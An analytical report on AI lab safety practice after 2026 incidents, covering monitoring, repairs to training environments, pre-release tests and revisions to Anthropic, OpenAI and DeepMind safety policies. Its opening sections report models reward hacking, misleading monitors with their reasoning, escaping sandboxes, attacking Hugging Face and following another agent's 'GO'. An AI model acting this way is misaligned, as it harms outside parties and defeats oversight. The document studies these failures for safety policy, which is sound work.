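The tests on old transcripts also showed that a model's written reasoning can either help or hinder a monitor. Mythos 5's reasoning misled the offline monitor, which did better without it. But the monitor noticed the harm from the internal research model only because the model wrote about it, and flagged nothing when shown the actions alone. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raises an alarm. That would catch both cases, but it would take roughly twice the compute and produce more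 false alarms.

Monitoring during training may also teach a model to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour, if the model loses reward whenever it's caught. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for its training environments to avoid encouraging this, but doesn't explain how.

### Repairing the training environments

Anthropic was worried about its training environments well before it knew of any break-ins. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had started addressing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than its systems could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, which could teach them to hide their real reasoning.

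In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to use. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use.

That figure covers broken tasks and configuration errors as well as opportunities for reward hacking, so it does not mean that a tenth of the training taught models to cheat. It is still high for a company that had been monitoring the problem since Claude Sonnet 3.7. The repair was also incomplete, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in use. Anthropic has since begun tightening the rules for dismissing warnings.

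To measure how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. It then placed this model and eight ordinary Claude models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model trained on the faulty environments carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, and the others never did. This is fairly strong evidence that training on tasks that allow cheating can make a model willing to attack outsiders. But faulty tasks made up a far larger share of this model's training than of a normal model's, so the result does not show that the faults left in ordinary training caused the real incidents.

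Anthropic also regrets a decision about Mythos 5 itself. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them on a few early environments that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The second version was trained without those environments and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

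Anthropic now calls the removal of those environments a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with more environments of this kind. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic says it will not accept such a compromise again in more powerful models. But the same pressure will return, because users notice immediately when a model gives up too easily, while recklessness may appear only in rare situations.

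OpenAI is similarly expanding its use of graders that judge how a model completed a task and reward it for stopping safely when a task is broken. It is also building environments that teach agents to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them. In July, one agent hesitated to attack Hugging Face, then went ahead because another agent posted "GO".

### New tests before release

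Anthropic audits every model for misaligned behaviour before release. It admits that these audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present" in the models behind the incidents. Earlier audits had found milder forms of the same faults, but Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

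It has added such exercises to its standard tests, along with tasks that a model cannot complete without breaking out of its sandbox. The table gives the share of runs in which selected models misbehaved.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
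| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behave much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but Mythos 5 was an outlier. In the hacking exercise, the two newer models behaved no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and possibly a little worse. The improvement in sandbox escapes is more convincing because it also holds against those older models.

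A low score does not guarantee safe behaviour either, since Opus 4.7 scored 22 per cent and still attacked a real company in four runs. However, the percentages probably exaggerate how often a model would misbehave in practice, because an AI auditor tries to provoke it. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, but Mythos 5 said the same of its surroundings when they were real.

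After its own incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This suggests that OpenAI could make its tests much safer by keeping some of those protections on, but it would then learn less about what the model can do without them, which is what those tests are meant to measure.

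### Safety cases before large training runs

OpenAI did not plan to release its research model, so the model would never have had a pre-release review. Such a review also comes too late for any model that can do damage during training. OpenAI has proposed writing safety cases before large training runs, which would move the argument about risk earlier.

Such an argument is harder to make than one about a finished model, because the developer can't test the model yet and has to predict its behaviour from smaller or earlier ones. OpenAI was already gathering this kind of evidence in August, when it held back its largest run and studied smaller ones first. But the forbidden communication between agents became more serious during a single training run, so a small run might end before behaviour like that appears.

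A safety case for training would therefore need limits that apply during the run as well as evidence from before it. For example, a developer could commit to stopping if monitors find forbidden communication in more than a set share of tasks. OpenAI says it is introducing severity thresholds for deciding whether to contain a problem at once, repair it during training or wait until the next run. It has not published the values, so outsiders cannot tell whether the habits that preceded the Hugging Face attack would have stopped the run.

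### Did the corrections work?

OpenAI's September incident is the best available test. By the company's account, monitoring flagged a model within 15 minutes after it reached the live internet. Isolation had failed again despite the new network controls, but detection was far faster than in the spring and summer, when 68 days passed between the first message on the board and the end of the test.

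One quick detection cannot show how often the system works, since escapes that it missed would not appear in OpenAI's record.

There is less evidence that the models themselves have become safer. Anthropic's newer models still take harmful actions in about a third of its simulated hacking exercises. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Giving up a release is expensive, so the decision is better evidence of caution than a new rule would be. It also means that after months of changes to training, OpenAI still had no successor to Astra that it was willing to release.

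## Revising the written safety policy

OpenAI and Anthropic changed how they train and test models within weeks of the incidents of summer 2026. A change in practice lasts only as long as managers keep it up, but a rule in a published policy is harder to drop quietly because employees and critics can point to it when the company breaks it. The company can still rewrite the rule, and it may use its experience to improve the rule or as an excuse to loosen it.

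### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. It lists the changes in a changelog at the end of the policy and usually gives a reason. It does not rate the changes as stricter or looser, so the last column below is a matter of judgement.

| Version | Main changes | Experience or reason given | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
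|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First version | None yet | New |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A case that the model is safely below each threshold replaces fixed tests; routine tests every six months, not three; new threshold for AI research; the threshold for self-replication now only prompts more testing | A year of use, in which frequent deadlines left little time to improve the tests | Mixed, looser on procedure |
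| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; two AI research thresholds instead of one; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop several kinds of insider | None, only an argument about threats | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Conditional commitments replace the promise to stop without adequate safeguards; public roadmap, Risk Reports and some outside review | Two and a half years of use, including ASL-3 | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
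| 3.1, April 2026 | More precise AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic may always pause | Readers found the wording unclear | Clearer |
| 3.2, April 2026 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside review | None | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | The old one fitted the threat less well | Clearer, by Anthropic's account |
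| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold; Risk Reports may leave out the last 30 days; fewer employees have to receive the full text; Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted something | Internal discussion, company growth and the difficulty of covering last-minute changes | Mixed |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors.

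Over the whole period, Anthropic replaced specific requirements with general ones and took on more reporting duties. General requirements are easier to adapt when methods change, but outsiders will find it harder to show that the company has broken them.

The most easily overlooked change is in version 2.1, where Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The tests for ASL-4 would have been due roughly when Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, about seven weeks later. Anthropic's reason, that dangerous abilities do not all develop together, is sound, but Anthropic could have kept the deadline and defined tests for each ability separately. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

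### The shortfalls of October 2024

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* presented version 2.0 as the result of a year of applying the policy. On the same day, Anthropic published four cases in which it had not fully followed the first version, along with its response to each.

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months.
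- It replaced some placeholder tests of how well models work on their own, though the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It then clarified the policy.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting a model to perform at its best, such as having it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It then began tracking such gaps.
- Its tests in one area were not designed to show that a model would stay below the threshold even if scaled up sixfold. It then replaced this buffer with a duty to estimate informally how further scaling would affect the results.

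Anthropic judged that all four had posed minimal risk. It concluded from them that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its own compliance better.

Anthropic changed or clarified the rule in three of the four cases. It changed its practice only in response to the missing techniques. That shortfall was the most serious because a test that fails to draw out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look safe, while a three-day delay rarely matters.

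Anthropic had missed a testing deadline by three days, but its better reason for doubling the interval from three months to six was that the shorter schedule had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well. A longer interval leaves more time for a model to improve unnoticed. If a model's ability on some task doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. Anthropic therefore needed a larger buffer, but in the same revision it dropped its fixed buffer because it could not predict abilities well enough to interpret the number. As a safeguard, Anthropic still has to test again when effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power, grows fourfold.

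Anthropic deserves credit for reporting these lapses, since nobody outside the company could have known about most of them. But they were small compared with the later discovery that the biological classifiers had been off on the contractors' platforms.

Anthropic has since formalised how it handles suspected violations. In March 2026, it published an updated procedure that gives employees more ways to report them and lets staff ask informally whether something is a violation. Under version 3.4, employees can report anonymously and choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives a quarterly summary of reports, whether or not they proved correct. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any correct report that involves a significant safety risk, but it may decide whether to tell the public.

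### Why the thresholds did not settle the question

Anthropic's original policy consisted of if-then commitments, which work only if someone can tell whether a model has reached a threshold. After two and a half years, Anthropic concluded that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected.

The lab gave biology as its example. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high either, because a model can answer questions about viruses without being able to guide a novice through months of laboratory work.

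A short calculation shows why an easy test stops being useful. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, and every dangerous model would pass the test.

chance that a model which passes is dangerous = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × share of harmless models that pass)

If only 5 per cent of harmless models pass the test, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous to about 90 per cent. If 80 per cent of them pass, it raises the chance only to about 35 per cent, so the evaluators learn little from it. A model that failed could still be considered harmless, but models no longer fail.

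Better evidence takes longer to collect. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended. If a trial takes nine months and a developer releases a new model every three months, the results apply to a model three generations old.

The AI research thresholds caused similar trouble. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It had therefore already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, without first establishing that the model had crossed the threshold.

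Acting early in this way deals with the danger from the company's own models but does little to persuade anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could show governments and competitors the evidence and ask them to act too. A company that says it is taking precautions because it might have built something dangerous has a much weaker argument.

### What Anthropic concluded from ASL-3

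Version 3.0 took effect two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6. In explaining it, Anthropic listed successes as well as failures. The policy had pushed it to build better safeguards, especially the classifiers. ASL-3 had proved feasible at a reasonable cost to the company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies had added classifiers against biological weapons. Lawmakers had drawn on the same principles.

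The falling cost of the classifiers supports the claim about ASL-3, but Anthropic made that claim too early. At that time, the biological classifiers had been off on the contractors' platforms for nine months. Two months later, the company moved about 150 engineers to security and related work. The version of ASL-3 that Anthropic was running was affordable, but it had this large gap in coverage and security that the company soon found inadequate.

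Anthropic named two failures besides the ambiguous thresholds. First, governments had acted slowly, and politicians had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. Second, the company doubted that it could meet the highest levels of its policy alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which considers the highest of its five security levels for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible".

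Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It could have technically kept its promises by making the ASL-4 and ASL-5 requirements easy to meet, but it rejected this because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy. The table follows the wording of version 3.4.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every leading developer |
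|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that neither ordinary use nor stolen weights make a catastrophe by small groups significantly more likely |
| Replacing scarce experts in developing novel weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |
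| AI systems able to sabotage high-stakes work | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour and on its monitoring | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research | Security research, records of all critical AI development, alignment tests, internal red-teaming and Risk Reports | Protection against top-tier states and against the company's own most privileged staff |

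Anthropic expects its plan to meet the recommendation for the first threshold. The gap between the plan and the recommendation is widest for the last threshold, where Anthropic plans several projects but does not promise that they will be enough. This is more honest than making a promise it expects to break, but it means that the policy requires less certainty from Anthropic where Anthropic thinks the danger is greatest.

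### The promise to stop

In version 2.2, Anthropic called its policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptably low. The commitment applied whatever other companies did. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has committed to delay only in certain situations, all involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold.

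- If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will, it must delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. The duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic must delay until its own protection is at least as good.

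In a third situation, a competitor has found a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. The company must then make a significant effort to match it but does not have to delay.

These conditions do not require Anthropic to delay in the situation it considers most likely to cause trouble, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. Even a clear lead may not last long enough to finish the safety work. If Anthropic is six months ahead and needs eight months to make its model safe, it must start to delay, but it is allowed to go ahead with the work unfinished if a competitor catches up after six months.

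Critics object that Anthropic broke its word. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. These people may include Anthropic's own recruits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of them joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. If they came partly because of a promise to stop, Anthropic benefited from the promise and then withdrew it before having to keep it.

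The timing supports the critics. For models at the ASL-3 level, the promise had required expensive work but no halt. It would have restricted Anthropic severely at the higher levels, for which the company had not worked out safeguards. Anthropic said openly that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

Anthropic replied that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company could also defend version 3.0 by pointing out that nothing prevents it from pausing voluntarily, as it stated explicitly in version 3.1.

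This argument has some merit, but Anthropic did not learn it from experience. When it wrote the first policy, it already recognised that a single company might be unable to meet the later levels, and it hoped that governments would be helping by then. It later learned that they were not. Anthropic itself also said that it had not yet paused and been overtaken by a competitor, but that this looked likely enough to prepare for.

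The old promise was also valuable because it had no conditions, so competitors and governments could plan on Anthropic stopping if its safeguards fell short. Under the new policy, each developer may wait for the others to show restraint first. The main disagreement is about whether one company's promise would have led others to slow down or only removed a careful company from the race, and Version 3.0 replaced the promise before anyone could find out.

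### Public goals and how Anthropic graded them

Anthropic replaced part of the old pressure with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic publishes grades of its own progress and promises to avoid weakening a goal simply because it cannot reach it.

Anthropic keeps an archive of its past goals online with their original wording. The clearest success among them is the internal red-teaming goal. An automated system competed with the bounty participants in 24 comparisons, covering 8 questions for each of 3 generations of biological classifiers. It beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one, and it took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. The result is impressive, and the goal was specific enough for outsiders to see what success meant. But Anthropic ran and judged the contest, which covered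 only the bounty's own questions.

Another goal was to make sure that training followed Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how the model should behave. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 October 2026 and retired the goal on 19 October without calling it complete. It had kept the document up to date and used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its alignment tests, but it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

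That is a fair reason to stop a duplicate check, provided the check could have found something. Anthropic could test this by adding a few bad examples to the data and seeing whether both processes catch them.

For its data retention goal, Anthropic finished an internal report before the deadline and promised to announce by 11 May whether it would set a follow-up goal. On 5 May it announced that it would not, explaining that it had already begun a major project, which internal processes would keep on schedule. Anthropic may be right that internal processes are enough, but the Roadmap exists because public deadlines are supposed to help with work that commercial priorities would otherwise push aside.

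A roadmap like this is most useful for noticing delays, but less useful for stopping a dangerous release because missing a goal has no automatic consequence.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports grew out of the Safeguards Report of May 2025, which the company found useful internally and for explaining the risks to the public. Unlike a system card, which describes one model at its release, a Risk Report covers the company's models together, and Anthropic has to state in it how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it.

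If Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep that safeguard in place or track and report any noteworthy change to it. Each report must also review what has changed since the last one, including missed Roadmap goals and decisions to use new models internally between reports, so that important changes are at least on record even if they come to light months later.

If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends largely on competitors posing similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it. This is a useful check on justifying risks by pointing to competitors, but those two executives first decide how much the case depends on that justification.

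The reports do not guarantee that Anthropic follows up on its own questions, such as how long it takes to fix jailbreaks. Version 3.4 also allows a report to describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier. Anthropic made this change so that staff would not have to rewrite a long analysis at the last minute. That is sensible, but 30 days is a long time because an AI agent can break into another company's systems over a weekend.

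### A threshold redefined three times in 2026

The AI research threshold is the best test of the new policy because Anthropic redefined the threshold twice after version 3.0 and then declared it crossed.

In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if AI could compress two years of progress from the period 2018 to 2024 into one. This could mean either that AI progress as a whole had doubled in speed or that researchers had become twice as productive. Version 3.1 specified the first meaning, which sets a higher threshold.

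The figures in Anthropic's policy illustrate the difference. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use 3 times as much computing power and find methods that are 3 times as efficient. The effective scale-up is then 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two, so progress has doubled in speed if developers achieve an 81-fold scale-up in one year.

speed of progress compared with normal = log(scale-up this year) ÷ log(scale-up in a normal year)

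If AI helps researchers improve their methods as much in one year as they normally would in two, but computing power still grows only threefold, the scale-up is 3 × 9 = 27. Progress is then 1.5 times as fast as normal, so the model does not cross the threshold.

Version 3.4 also excluded cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown. For example, a chip shortage might halve the speed of progress, and AI tools might then bring it back to its old speed. Anthropic decided that this should not count, even though AI made a dramatic difference, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement rather than any large contribution from AI. Progress must now be at least twice as fast as both the speed Anthropic would expect without major AI contributions and the fastest sustained speed it saw before them. AI must also plausibly account for much of the increase.

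Both revisions made the threshold harder to cross while Anthropic was approaching it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Version 3.4 had taken effect one week before 15 July.

METR published its review on 5 November with a longer study of Anthropic's internal data. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports the study's estimate that abilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had replaced a vague threshold with a number, but the best outside estimate was almost exactly that number, and the plausible range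 extended well above and below it. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the threshold had already been crossed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

Anthropic disclosed its decision in its stock market listing documents. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, it told US regulators on 2 November that it might be about to meet the threshold, and on 10 November that it had done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it based the decision on its overall progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic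 had said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet the threshold.

As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. The policy allows Anthropic to act on progress it "observes or expects", so it does not have to wait for proof from a particular model. This improves on the old approach because evidence about abilities tends to arrive late. Anthropic also declared the threshold crossed only four months after narrowing it, which weakens the suspicion that it made the change to avoid crossing it. However, the declaration came days after METR had published its doubts, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have decided as quickly without them.

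Reaching the threshold had limited automatic effects. Anthropic's policy ties the threshold to security projects, alignment tests and other measures the company had already planned, and to outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports. Three weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had retired the Roadmap goal that detailed the alignment tests, though it kept running them. The policy requires Anthropic to delay only if it also has a clear lead or if every competitor has contained the risk.

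Amodei disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had voluntarily postponed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and the protection of model weights, and it will wait longer if these are still not good enough in January. It is also trying out a rule that for 14 days after a new frontier model finishes training, staff may not use it to improve the next generation, though they may use it for safety and security work.

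In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued for slowing it down. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will give up some speed without a binding rule. It doesn't replace the old promise, because the company chose the length and conditions and could have chosen not to delay at all. The 14-day rule is also much weaker than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants lawmakers to require.

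### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has revised its framework less often. The company called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) a living document that would contain its latest lessons, and released Version 2 in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a sharper focus on particular risks and stronger requirements for reducing them.

Critics gave version 2 mixed reviews. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible and welcomed the added attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the first version had covered in one sentence. The Hugging Face breach showed that this risk deserved the attention, but also that naming it in the policy had not been enough to get someone to watch for it.

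OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk. The first version of its framework had set a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi was not convinced, arguing that a developer may still need to measure a risk that society also has to deal with. Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, covers harmful manipulation.

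The argument behind Anthropic's version 3.0 had also appeared in version 2 ten months earlier. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as the overall risk does not increase. This condition is easy to meet if the competitor's model has already made the situation dangerous, because OpenAI's own release then adds little risk. The change came soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said automation had helped the company find a good balance.

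After the Hugging Face breach, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin described OpenAI as rewriting the framework. OpenAI used the milder word "evolve". It said it needed a broader approach than the current framework, one that combines its safeguards for training and deployment. It also wants to involve outside organisations, but it set no date for the changes.

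It is intended to close a real gap, because a policy organised mainly around releases was badly suited to an attack by a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI changed its practice before its written policy, with stronger isolation, wider monitoring and the rule on pausing after an alert. This is the right order after an accident, since repairing a sandbox should not wait for a new policy. But version 2 is still the latest framework OpenAI has published, and so far the new measures appear only in its announcements. If managers decide that the monitoring costs too much, they can cut it back without amending the framework. The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November may become part of the new version.

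### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's recent revisions mostly added to its framework, above all the Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the Critical ones.

A lower level is a good response to the kind of ambiguity that troubled Anthropic. With a single threshold, the developer's response depends on whether a model has crossed it, which evaluators cannot judge with confidence. An earlier level lets the developer take some measures while that question is still open. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic says that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, with less demanding safeguards, but it did not add any.

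However, a lower level needs its own boundary, which evaluators may find just as hard to judge. Google DeepMind also promises only measures proportionate to the risk at this level, so it can decide how much to do.

### Five questions for judging a revision

A developer will say that experience made a policy change necessary whether it has learned something or wants an easier rule. Five questions help to distinguish these two motives.

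1. Did the developer name the evidence? "We have learned a lot" explains nothing, while a late round of tests or a failed trial gives readers something to examine.
2. Did it make the change well before the rule would have restricted it? A company that relaxes a rule just before the rule becomes expensive may be right, but it has an obvious motive.
3. Did protection rise or fall? A new rule can demand more reports and still allow a more dangerous release.
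4. Did it keep the old text visible? Without the old text, readers have to trust the company's description of what it changed.
5. Who approved it? Approval means more if it comes from people who do not gain from a faster release.

The table applies them to two changes in Anthropic's policy. Version 2.0 lengthened the testing interval, and version 3.0 ended the unconditional promise to stop.

| Question | Testing every six months instead of three | Conditional instead of unconditional promise to stop |
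|---|---|---|
| Evidence named? | Yes, one late round and a schedule that favoured frequent tests over good ones | Partly: ambiguous tests and slow governments, but no case of a careless competitor overtaking a careful one |
| Before the rule restricted Anthropic? | No, after it had missed the deadline | Only just, by its own account |
| Protection? | Fewer rounds, possibly better ones | Lower for future models, unchanged on paper for ASL-3, with more disclosure |
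| Old text visible? | Yes | Yes |
| Who approved it? | The board, after consulting the Trust | The board, after consulting the Trust |

The longer interval seems to be mostly a result of learning. Anthropic described a specific problem that the change plausibly addressed. The company could settle the remaining doubt by showing that its later tests elicited more capability from the models than the rushed ones had.

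Dropping the promise to stop mainly loosened Anthropic's policy, even though the company had learned how hard its thresholds were to apply. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to change how a company decides that a model is dangerous, but not what it does once it has decided. The case for dropping the promise depends on a prediction about competitors, which Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 could neither confirm nor refute.

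Anthropic does well on the fourth question in both cases. It keeps every old version of the policy online, which lets critics compare the promises word for word. The fifth question is harder to answer in its favour. Under its rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision and the board approves it. The Trust, which has no financial stake in a faster release, has only a right to be consulted on changes to the policy.

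## Outside review, reporting duties and sharing between companies

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power over Anthropic's Risk Reports than over the policy. Since version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, the Trust can request an outside review of all or part of a report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic also has to brief the Trust regularly on models in training, test results and safeguards.

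The Trust has rarely used this power. Zvi notes that it did not request a review of the August 2026 report, and says that if he were the Trust, he would at least request one next time. The Trust may also ask for a private review, which would inform only the Trust and the company.

### When Anthropic has to invite reviewers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report is that heavily redacted. If none of them does, employees could object, since at least 200 of them see the full text.

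The second condition makes sense because readers can check a complete report themselves. The first is harder to justify, because Anthropic could withhold most of a report's evidence on biological weapons or stolen weights and still not have to show it to anyone outside the company, as long as its models were below the AI research threshold.

Anthropic declared in November that this threshold had been crossed, so the next report, due by February 2027, should be the first test of the rule. Read literally, the rule might not apply yet, because it refers to a model that crosses the threshold, whereas Anthropic based its declaration on overall progress and said that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably did not meet it. But the policy also says Anthropic will get a review from at least one outside expert at this threshold, so refusing one would be hard to defend.

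Reviewers must understand how safety tests can mislead, and must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. The policy also excludes teams that depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, but that rule would still allow a firm that earned 80 per cent of its revenue from AI developers.

Anthropic gives reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect its legal rights. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The comments may criticise the reasoning, the estimate of risk and the redactions, but not reveal confidential information. By the time they review it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report, and the models it covers are usually in use. It is therefore easier for reviewers to embarrass the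 company over a bad decision than to prevent one. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the Trust look at the report.

About once a year, an outside firm also has to check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The firm doesn't assess the quality of the decisions, so a company could publish a poor risk analysis on time and still pass.

### What the pilot reviews found

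METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk analyses five times without any rule requiring it. The table shows four of those reviews.

| Review published | What METR reviewed | What it could see | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models | Drafts with and without redactions, plus written and spoken answers | The redactions were justified on balance |
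| March 2026 | The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other material | Mostly clear evidence, with more analysis needed in places |
| May 2026 | The section on automated research in the February Risk Report | Additional non-public material | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| November 2026 | The same section of the August report | The private version and extensive internal data | Low risk, but a threshold that the models had plausibly crossed |

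In the first pilot, Anthropic's report and the review both went through several revisions as the two sides exchanged comments (METR, 2025). This probably improved both, but readers cannot tell from the final versions what the reviewers originally objected to. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR published reviews of two versions and an appendix on how they differed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the later version.

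The May review is the best evidence that these reviewers are willing to disagree. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rejected the argument as inadequate. Anthropic's conclusion could still have been right, but a company that relies on a weak argument may not notice when its conclusion stops being true.

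The fifth review, published on 20 October, had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions, which is reassuring about this review. But when a company can veto publication, the public sees only the reviews it allowed, so a series of favorable reviews would prove little.

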